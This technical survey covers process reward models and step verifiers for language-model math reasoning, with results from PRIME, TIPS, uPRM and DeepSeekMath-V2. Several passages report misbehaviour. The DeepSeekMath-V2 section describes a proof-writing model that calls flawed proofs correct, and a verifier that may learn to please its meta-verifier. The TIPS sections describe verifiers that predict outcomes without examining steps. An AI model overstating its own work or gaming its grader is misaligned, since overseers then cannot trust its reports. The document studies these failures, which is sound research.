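A total of 0.69 corresponds to a predicted probability of 2/3. Because the label is "right", training raises the total, but the label does not determine which line should get the credit. Ratios of 2, 1 and 1 would fit the label equally well, and the incorrect line "4 × 12 = 50" would then score highest in the solution.

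The running total also has an exact meaning. Let *x* be a partial solution and *z* a continuation. From the definition of the score, e^(*r*/*β*) equals π(*x*, *z*) / π_ref(*x*, *z*). Averaging this over continuations from the reference model gives

Σ_z π_ref(*z* | *x*) × [π(*x*) π(*z* | *x*)] / [π_ref(*x*) π_ref(*z* | *x*)] = π(*x*) / π_ref(*x*),

because π_ref(*z* | *x*) cancels and the probabilities π(*z* | *x*) sum to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by *β* gives the running total of the token rewards. The total after a step is therefore a kind of average of the final scores over all possible continuations, weighted towards the highest. With a very large *β* it approaches the ordinary average, which resembles a soft rollout label, and with a very small *β* it approaches the maximum, which resembles a hard one.

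Yuan and colleagues suggest that a value between these extremes could be more accurate than either, but the proof does not establish this. The identity holds for any two language models, even before training, and it describes the reward model's scores, which may be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues trained verifiers on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then tested them at choosing among 4, 16 or 64 answers to MATH problems from three solvers. Average accuracy was 50.4% for an implicit PRM trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions and 48.4% for one trained on solutions labelled individually. Their versions of Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, trained on the same data, scored 47.8% and 45.7%. Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as the implicit PRM trained on individual labels. The reference model's probabilities, with no reward training, already scored 45.8%, so all the scores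 fall within a fairly narrow range. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no gain, though Yuan and colleagues warn that noise in those labels could be the reason.

### Updating the reward model during training

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these token rewards to train a solver. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the solver changes, and collecting new step labels during training would cost too much. Their method, PRIME, needs only new final-answer checks:

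1. The solver and the reward model start as copies of the same fine-tuned model.
2. The solver writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the solver.
3. The reward model scores every token, then trains on the new right-or-wrong labels.
4. The solver trains on the token rewards and the final-answer rewards together.

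The solver started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when it was rewarded only for final answers. It also learned from its samples about 2.5 times as efficiently. Starting the reward model as a copy of the solver worked better than first training the reward model on additional solutions.

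Researchers have since adapted the log-ratio to agents, meaning models that act over many turns. *AgentRM* (2025) fits it to a progress score instead of a right-or-wrong label. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) fits it to comparisons between whole attempts. That paper describes PRIME as limited to right-or-wrong outcomes, but in PRIME, Cui and colleagues scored code by the share of tests it passed.

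PRIME's results concern the solver's accuracy, which token rewards can improve without reliably locating errors. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that implicit PRMs have the weakness shown in the baker table. Training constrains only the total score, so the step scores depend on how the model happens to divide it. They may then reflect formatting or other features that merely accompany correct answers.

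To fix this, they divide the running total by the number of tokens so far and train the resulting average to predict the outcome after every token. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised average *ProcessBench* F1 from 25.4 to 39.1, but accuracy at choosing among solutions rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%. The average is still trained to estimate the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct.

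*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* instead allows for errors that later steps undo. For each step, the verifier estimates a break probability, the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability, the chance that it fixes invalid reasoning. If *v* is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

*v* × (1 − break) + (1 − *v*) × repair.

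Only the final score has to match the outcome label. In the baker solution, a break probability of 0.90 would lower the score at line 1 to 0.10, and a high repair probability at line 2 would raise it again. The verifier could then match the label "right" without accepting "4 × 12 = 50", although it would still treat the second mistake as a repair.

The full method also uses human step labels. Without them, average accuracy at choosing among solutions barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.2%, but *ProcessBench* F1 fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Outcome labels seem to be enough for picking a good answer but much less adequate for finding mistakes. Even the outcome-only version used a language-model judge to filter its labels.

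### Rewarding only the final verdict

In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that has the verifier write out its checks. They call it TIPS, for Thinking-Induced Process Supervision. It works as follows:

1. The verifier reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps.
2. It reasons about the solution in writing.
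3. It labels every step right or wrong, counting later steps that rely on an error as wrong.
4. It predicts whether the final answer is right.
5. The reward is 1 if this last prediction matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise. Nothing checks the step labels.

The verifier checks each solution several times, and training compares the rewards of these attempts. An attempt earns 1 if it predicts the outcome correctly and 0 otherwise. If six of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.75. Subtracting that average gives each correct attempt a value of 0.25 and each incorrect one −0.75. Training applies an attempt's value to all of its tokens, including the reasoning and the step labels. Careful checking therefore becomes more common if it leads to better predictions.

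On the flawed baker solution it can do the opposite:

| Labels for the three lines | Predicted outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right, right, right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Right | 1 |

An attempt that finds the mistake and concludes that the answer must be wrong gets no reward. An attempt that misses the mistake gets full reward, as does one that marks the lines wrong but still recognises that 84 is the right answer. Because the reward does not favour finding the mistake over missing it, TIPS depends on solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake being a minority of its training data.

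### What the information bound guarantees

Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory:

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

*Z* is the written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome and *R* what the model has worked out internally before it starts to write. The left side measures, in bits, how much the reasoning reveals about the step labels beyond what *R* already reveals. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

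- *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything. It is near zero if the model can tell at a glance whether the answer is right.
- *H*_b(*P*ₑ) is the allowance for wrong predictions, where *P*ₑ is their rate. It is 0.29 bits at an error rate of 5%, 0.72 at 20% and 1 at 50%.
- *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were right. It is small when wrong steps nearly always spoil the answer, and it grows when mistakes often cancel out.

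Suppose the outcome has 0.9 bits of uncertainty beforehand, the verifier mispredicts it 5% of the time, and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits of information about the steps. At an error rate of 20%, this minimum falls to 0.08 bits.

This guarantee is weak. An outcome with two possible values carries at most one bit, whereas finding the first error among ten steps, or establishing that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. Reasoning that contained only a correct verdict would satisfy the bound, because the verdict itself carries some information about the steps. The bound also applies to the written reasoning, not to the step labels the verifier prints afterwards. The bound helps predict where the method should fail, but the evidence that TIPS finds errors has to come from the experiments.

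### How well TIPS finds errors

Fan and colleagues trained on 3,200 solutions to problems from MATH. They used two versions of Qwen3-4B, the ordinary Instruct version and the Thinking version, which reasons at greater length. They also retrained AutoPSV and an implicit PRM on the Instruct version.

| Starting model | Training | Labelled solutions | Average *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | None, only a prompt | 0 | 60.3 |
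| Thinking | TIPS | 3,200 | 85.2 |
| Instruct | None, only a prompt | 0 | 63.8 |
| Instruct | TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7 |
| Instruct | AutoPSV | 197,000 | 45.3 |
| Instruct | Implicit PRM | 197,000 | 41.5 |

The score of 85.2 is the highest of any trained PRM in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters, and is 2.7 points below o1-mini's. The fair score to compare with AutoPSV and the implicit PRM is 77.7, because the verifier that achieved it started from the same model as those two. Most of its lead over them existed before training, since the untrained Instruct model, when prompted to check the steps, already beat both methods by more than 18 points.

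The Thinking model's gain may also overstate how much it learned about finding errors. Before training, it scored only 52.1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, although it solves 80% of the problems on the 2026 AIME. Some of the gain probably came from learning to apply the labelling rules. Training raised average accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3% when the model chose among eight answers from another solver.

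The gains do not seem to come from better problem-solving. When Fan and colleagues trained another copy of the Instruct model to solve problems instead of judging solutions, its *ProcessBench* score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS raised the score by 13.9 points without improving the model's results on two recent competitions.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the trained Instruct model's feedback on 60 *ProcessBench* solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those. In the other nine, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, which an F1 score does not measure.

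Written reasoning was essential. When the Instruct model had to print labels immediately, it started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points. The accuracy of its outcome predictions fell by 5.6 points, whereas with reasoning it rose by 17.6. Without reasoning, the model gave almost the same output on every attempt, so training had little difference in reward to learn from. With reasoning, its attempts averaged about 1,800 tokens and varied enough for training to favour the better checks. This experiment shows that the training needs varied attempts, but it cannot separate their benefit from that of checking each step in writing.

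### Where the training goes wrong

A verifier can predict the outcome without examining the steps. For the baker problem, it could calculate the answer of 84 dollars itself, compare that with the last line and answer "right". A model is more likely to take this shortcut when it is better at solving the training problems, and a correct verdict doesn't show whether it did.

Something similar may have happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its *ProcessBench* score peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the same model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on both measures and then held steady. TIPS needs few labels partly because the starting model can already check steps, and in this case that ability came from a stronger model.

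Without step labels, a developer would not see such a decline directly. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the written reasoning starts to shorten. This worked in their experiments, but checking against a small set of human-labelled solutions during training would be safer.

The gains were smaller on agent tasks, such as searching the web or handling a customer's request. On AgentProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong action, the Thinking model's accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained 17.2 points on one group of tasks and lost 3.2 on another. An agent can fail without taking any plainly wrong action, for example by never looking for a second source or by spending its time on an unproductive search. Knowing that it failed then gives little information about which step to mark, which makes *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)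 large in the bound.

### When outcome labels are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions outcome labels are nearly as informative as step labels for training a solver. Their method looks for step rewards whose sum matches the total reward of each recorded solution, then trains the solver on those step rewards. With *H* steps and *n* recorded solutions, the error in judging how well a solver performs is at most proportional to

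*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|ℛ| / *δ*) / *n*).

|ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, *δ* is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and *C* measures how well the recorded data cover the situations the new solver will meet. If the new solver takes some step from some situation ten times as often as the old one did, *C* is at least 10.

Errors in the step rewards can cancel within a solution, so the method could overvalue one step, undervalue the next and still get the total right. The proof shows that such errors can be detected if the same situation occurs in many solutions with different beginnings and endings. In the baker problem, other solutions that reach "50 rolls" and end at 88 dollars would show that "4 × 12 = 50" should get little credit.

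The result rests on several assumptions:

- The total reward is the sum of separate step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The solutions were already on file before training began, and they cover what the new solver will do.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet for language models. The situation at any point is the entire text so far, so two solutions rarely share a situation unless they begin with identical text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure, *C*, becomes a comparison of whole solutions here. If a new solver is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 steps, *C* reaches 2²⁰, or about a million. Even if *C* stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions for the same guarantee.

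The theorem is also about training a good solver, which is different from recognising correct steps. If every line of the flawed baker solution is wrong but the final answer is right, the lines' correctness labels cannot add up to the outcome label. The method would have to find step rewards that measure something else, such as progress towards 84.

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step by the change in any fixed solver's chance of success does not change which solver is best, because these changes add up to the total reward minus a constant. Rewarding the chance of success itself can make the wrong solver score highest, and they construct a case where this loses at least a third of the maximum reward. This supports using the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues rather than rollout success rates directly.

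*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about outcome labels. For solutions of *n* steps without redundancy, it derives that outcome labels require more examples than step labels by a factor proportional to *n* / ln *n*. The value of *n* / ln *n* is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The proof uses *n* solvers that are equally likely to reach the right answer, each with a different weak step. Final answers alone give almost no information about which step is weak, while step labels show it directly.

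The two results are compatible, because Jia and colleagues ignore any factor that grows only as a power of the number of steps, and *n* / ln *n* is smaller than *n*. But a developer may still spend less by labeling final answers, even with seven or twenty times as many examples, if a program can check the answers and people would have to check the steps. Neither analysis covers a verifier that can already check arithmetic before training, and that ability is probably why 3,200 outcome labels were enough for TIPS.

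## Having the model check its own steps

A solver can also check its own steps, which requires no second model and, if prompting is enough, no training. But the misreading that caused an error can also keep the check from catching it. Suppose a model reads the baker problem as meaning that 6 rolls burn on every tray. It calculates that 48 − 24 = 24 rolls are left and that the income is 48 dollars. If the same model then checks this solution, it will probably read the problem the same way and approve every line.

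A slip such as "4 × 12 = 50" is easier to catch because a model that usually multiplies correctly will probably get 48 on a second attempt, and the mismatch exposes the mistake. Self-checking can therefore remove errors that vary between attempts, but to remove errors that recur, the checker needs information that the solver did not have.

### Checking with a prompt alone

The early results were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In the last column of the table, a program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the reviews once the model got it right.

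| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews stop at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the correct answers were not used to decide when to stop, every review left accuracy below that of the first answer. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The last column, where the correct answers were used, shows why earlier papers had reported gains. Its results are weak evidence of self-checking, because CommonSenseQA is multiple choice and even random guessing would improve accuracy if it were stopped at the right option.

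That experiment reviewed whole answers. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, checked each step instead. Ling, Fang and colleagues had already found, in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), that GPT-3.5 approves nearly everything when simply prompted to verify whole solutions. It accepted 98% of those to GSM8K problems and all of those to MATH problems, whether they were right or wrong. SelfCheck works as follows:

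1. The model states what the step is meant to achieve.
2. It picks out the facts and earlier steps that the step relies on.
3. In a fresh context, it carries out the step from those facts, without seeing the original.
4. It compares the two results and reports whether they agree, contradict each other or are unrelated.

For "50 − 6 = 42", the model would receive the 50 rolls and the 6 burnt ones, calculate 44 and report a contradiction. It would accept "42 × 2 = 84" because the check takes earlier steps as given and marks only the lines that introduce a mistake. A solution with *c* contradictions and *u* unrelated results scores 2 / (1 + e^(*c* + 0.3*u*)). A solution with neither scores 1, and the flawed baker solution, with two contradictions, scores 0.24.

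Miao and colleagues compared several versions of self-checking on 100 questions from MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. Each version's score was the average of the share of right solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Checking the whole solution at once scored 55.0%, and checking each step with a single prompt scored 57.2%. Picking out the relevant facts before looking for errors raised the score to 63.1%, and redoing the step from those facts brought a somewhat smaller gain, to 66.7%.

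They also had GPT-3.5, the weaker model, check GPT-4's solutions. On GSM8K and MathQA, this led to correct answers slightly more often than having GPT-4 check itself (88.1% against 86.9%, and 81.2% against 80.9%, respectively). On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4 was the better checker. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did better on the first two datasets because different models make less similar errors. The differences are only a few questions out of 500, but later work supports the explanation.

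### Errors that the solver and the checker share

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. (This is a different group from the Lu and colleagues who built AutoPSV.) They measure how much a verifier helps by its gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. About 83% of the accepted solutions are then right, a gain of 23 points. If the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 4 points. The verifier's accuracy can hide this problem. When the solver is usually right, a verifier that accepts everything looks accurate but produces no gain.

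Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in their family. In a closer comparison of 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's text resembled their own. Reinforcement learning on reasoning widened the gap between self-checking and cross-family checking, since it made Qwen models worse at rejecting their own wrong solutions but more useful for checking other families.

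There are two other possible explanations besides shared misconceptions. First, the newer models often check their work as they solve. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Any errors left in a solution that includes a check were already missed once, so a second check by the same model may find few of them. Second, a strong solver's mistakes come mostly from hard problems, where any checker would struggle.

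*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these effects more carefully, using medical questions about images. Each verifier judged the same wrong answers from six models, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. After statistical adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the verifier had produced it. As a hypothetical example, if a verifier accepts 40% of comparable wrong answers from other models, odds 1.5 times as high for its own would mean accepting 50% of those. The size of the effect may well differ for mathematics, but this is the clearest evidence that a model is worse at detecting its own errors than those of other models.

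The simplest remedy is to choose a verifier from another model family. The kind of task also matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as answering.

### Training on the model's own opinion

Training cannot remove a shared error if the labels come only from the model that makes it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) studies solvers whose rewards come from their own confidence or from a majority vote among their own answers. Suppose a solver answers the baker problem with 84 dollars 60% of the time and, by misreading it, with 48 dollars 40% of the time. Rewarding the majority answer pushes the solver towards giving 84 every time, but if 48 were the more common answer, the same reward would push it towards 48.

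He and colleagues call this sharpening, and they find in their analysis that all such rewards lead to it. In their experiments, performance rose at first and later fell with every method. When it fell depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its correctness. Changing the training settings did not prevent the fall, but training on a small set of problems did.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) traces the collapse to a reward that the solver produces from a single view of the data. It adds a second view of the data or takes the reward from something other than the current solver. In several settings, the results matched or exceeded those from training on correct answers, and accuracy reached up to 94.01% on GSM8K. A second view can help only with errors that depend on the view. Rewording the baker problem to say "6 rolls in all" removes the misreading, but a rewording that keeps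 the ambiguity will probably keep the error.

He et al. report that improvement lasts longer when the reward comes from a check that is easier than the task, though they call this evidence preliminary. This raises the question of what a step verifier has that the solver lacked.

### Comparing solutions to find the first error

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closest to adding nothing. Its verifier, uPRM, learns from the judgments of an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without step labels or reference answers. The judge reads a solution in which a "+" or "−" follows each step. To score step *j* as the first wrong one, the method marks the earlier steps "+" and step *j* "−", then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge gives to those marks:

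*S*(*j*) = log *p*ⱼ⁻ + Σ_{t<j} log *p*ₜ⁺

If the solution has no error, the score is the sum of log *p*ₜ⁺ over all steps. Suppose the judge gives "+" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three lines of the flawed baker solution.

| Candidate | Marks | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 is the first error | − | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| Line 2 is the first error | + − | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | −2.12 |
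| Line 3 is the first error | + + − | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018 | −4.02 |
| No error | + + + | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162 | −1.82 |

Choosing the highest score gives line 1. The paper uses this as its baseline, with the judge scoring each solution separately.

uPRM improves on the baseline by scoring several solutions together. The method places about 13 of them in one prompt, each with its candidate marks, and averages their scores. The marks on earlier solutions then act as examples for later ones. If an earlier solution has "5 × 12 = 62" marked wrong, the judge will probably give a higher probability to "−" after "4 × 12 = 50". Marks that apply one standard consistently therefore get a higher joint score. Reinforcement learning trains a PRM, built on the same model, to choose marks with high joint scores. The finished PRM reads one solution at a time.

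A consistent standard can still be wrong. If every solution in the prompt is marked flawless, the judge picks up the pattern and predicts "+" everywhere with high confidence. Marking every first step wrong works just as well. To prevent this collapse, the researchers subtract a penalty when these two labels become too common:

penalty = max(0, *C* − 0.75*M*) / *N*

Each solution has a weight of 1 + log √(*T* + 1), where *T* is its number of steps. *M* is the total weight of all *N* solutions, and *C* is the weight of those labelled either flawless or wrong at the first step. With 13 solutions of equal length, the penalty starts when ten of them have one of these labels. The training objective also gives the PRM a bonus for keeping some probability on several positions. When this bonus was too small, the PRM became nearly certain too early, and when it was too large, it barely preferred any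 position.

The penalty assumes that at least about a quarter of the solutions first go wrong after step 1. This seems reasonable for PRM800K, because its collectors favoured convincing wrong solutions. It would be false for a strong solver's answers to easy problems. If 95% of those are flawless, even the correct labels incur the penalty, so a developer would have to add more flawed solutions or relax the limit.

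On *ProcessBench*, uPRM did better than the judge on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Judge, F1 | uPRM, F1 | First errors uPRM found | Flawless solutions uPRM passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44% | 89% |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34% | 48% |

The average rises from 37.2 to 48.4, a large gain for a method that uses no answers. That is still below the 56.5 scored by the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, and uPRM rejects about half of the flawless solutions on Omni-MATH. The baseline is also weak, because the judge has to print each mark without reasoning first. Fan and colleagues prompted a 4-billion-parameter model to write out its checks, and it scored 63.8 without extra training. That model is newer, but the comparison suggests trying written checks before training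 anything like uPRM.

When choosing among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, uPRM averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, and a PRM trained in the same setup on human labels averaged 60.0%. This near-tie is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the test barely distinguishes verifiers that find errors well from those that don't. All ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect choice would have scored 69.1%. Math-Shepherd's original PRM scored 60.4% despite an average F1 of only 31.5 on *ProcessBench*. uPRM helped more with a weak solver, where a search guided by its scores beat majority voting by 6.9 points.

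uPRM's training solutions came from PRM800K, without the labels. A model based on GPT-4 had written them, so the Qwen judge was mostly looking at another family's mistakes, which is the easier case according to Lu and colleagues. The collectors had also used a PRM trained on human labels to choose which solutions to include. The method therefore did get outside information, even though nobody gave it a label. Someone who has a model judge solutions it wrote itself should expect worse results.

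### Learning to find flaws without the worked solution

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give the checker a worked solution during training. A model that cannot find a flaw unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. They use two copies of the same model:

1. The solver attempts a problem.
2. An informed copy reads the problem, the attempt and the worked solution. It can give a verdict and explain what is wrong.
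3. The verifier, another copy, reads only the problem and the attempt. As it writes its own feedback, training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the informed copy.

Let *x* be the problem, *y* the attempt and *w* the worked solution. If *V* is the verifier and *V*\* the informed copy, training minimises

average of *D*(*V*(· | *x*, *y*), *V*\*(· | *x*, *y*, *w*)) + *λ* × verdict loss.

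*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The verdict loss comes from reinforcement learning that rewards the verifier for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right, and *λ* is the weight on that loss.

The two parts can conflict. In the flawed baker solution, the informed copy can detect that the worked solution has 48 where the attempt has 50. But the attempt ends at 84, so the verdict reward favours accepting it.

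Ordinary fine-tuning on feedback written by the informed copy brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the verifier trains only on the informed copy's text, so it doesn't learn how to continue its own text at test time once that text drifts from what it saw in training. They do not claim that fine-tuning always fails this way. Training on the verdict reward alone helped only slightly.

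In the test, the solver writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the solver revises it if needed, for up to 20 rounds. The table shows the share of correct answers on science questions. "Hardest" questions are those Qwen3-8B had failed in all its earlier attempts, and "hard" ones are those it had solved less than 20% of the time.

| Solver | Verifier | Hardest | Hard |
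|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The untrained verifier was useless here, but the trained one let the small solver outperform models up to 30 times its size. Those larger models had no verifier and did not revise their answers, so the comparison doesn't control for computation. The gain was smaller in mathematics, where accuracy on hard problems was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one.

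Training improved both the verifier's verdicts and its explanations. To measure the effect of the explanations alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones. On hard mathematics problems, explanations from the untrained model raised accuracy by 5.2 points over just telling the solver that its answer appeared wrong. Explanations from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

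In one of their examples, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 before it. The solver assumed that the sequence's limit was the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010. The correct answer is 1347, because the later starting terms stay in the running average longer and so count for more. The untrained verifier accepted 1010, but the trained one rejected it and pointed to the assumption about the plain average.

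Other explanations are less reliable, even when the verdict is correct. In a problem about a watch that runs slow, the trained verifier correctly rejects the answer but calls the solver's elapsed time of 140 hours wrong, then calculates 140 hours itself. The solver's real mistake was to treat 140 hours on the slow watch as 140 hours of actual time.

Wu and Raghunathan's method produces written feedback on a solution instead of a label for each step. A developer who wants step labels could prompt the verifier to name the first wrong step, but would have to test separately how often it names the right one. Training also requires a worked solution to every problem, which is expensive to obtain. Wu and Raghunathan also use the feedback to train the solver.

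### Training one model to solve and to check

Reference answers can also train a model to judge its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary training on the same problems. One copy of a model earned a reward for solving problems, and another earned one only for saying correctly whether its own answers were right.

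The copy of the model trained as a checker sampled eight solutions per problem, and a program compared each one with the reference answer. The researchers dropped problems where every solution was wrong and gave the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge, so that approving everything would not be a successful strategy.

They then tested how accurately the models judged solutions written by a different model, and how many problems they solved on average across six benchmarks:

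| Qwen2.5 model | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check teaches a model to solve problems, but not the reverse. Their two smaller models support the finding that learning to solve does not teach checking. In the largest, however, training to solve improved checking almost as much as training to check did, so the difference may disappear in still larger models, which they did not test.

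The second half is more consistent. Training a model only to check solutions gave about the same solving accuracy as training it to solve problems, with much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. The researchers attribute this to the model recognising its mistakes sooner. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often. Another likely reason is that training to check also gives practice in solving, since a good way to judge an answer is to solve the problem and compare the results.

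Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average accuracy for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%. At test time, adding the trained checker's judgments to a majority vote raised the smallest model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 55.2% to 56.4%, whereas adding the untrained model's judgments made almost no difference.

This method uses the reference answer as its outside information, so training would reward the model for approving the flawed baker solution. Unlike TIPS, Fan and colleagues' method, it never has the model mark individual steps.

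### Starting from expert grades

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so its verifier needs another source of labels. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with labels from mathematicians. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, generated attempts with a DeepSeek model and had the mathematicians grade a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then grade it. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematician's grade and *s*′ was the verifier's.

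Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right grade earns full reward even if the flaw it reports doesn't exist. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's analyses, and the team used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. Part of this increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, even if they are no better.

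The team also trained a model to write proofs. When it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. To counter this, the team based 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the honesty of the self-assessment. The model can earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the proof is worthless, but it earns nothing if it presents the proof as complete.

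As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers noticed that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and used this to automate the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks that report several times and keeps it if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest grade given, the proof gets that grade.
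4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts.

This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. People had graded proofs and analyses at the start, and the later labels extended their grading to new proofs. The team says its quality checks showed that these labels agreed well with experts but gives no figures. Like Wu and Raghunathan's written feedback, the labels apply to a whole proof, although the analysis may identify the faulty step.

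Repeated checking helps with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of eight will find it 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, it will judge the proof complete however many analyses it runs. Step 4 then labels the proof 1 without expert review. This is a real risk here because the proof writer started from the verifier's weights, so the two may well miss the same flaws.

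The competition results suggest that such blind spots were uncommon at this level. Experts graded the final model's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of six. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and in the others the model had usually identified the real flaw. On harder problems, a team using this process should still have experts read some of the proofs that pass every check, since a shared error would appear in those proofs.

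## Choosing between generated labels, human labels and a stronger teacher

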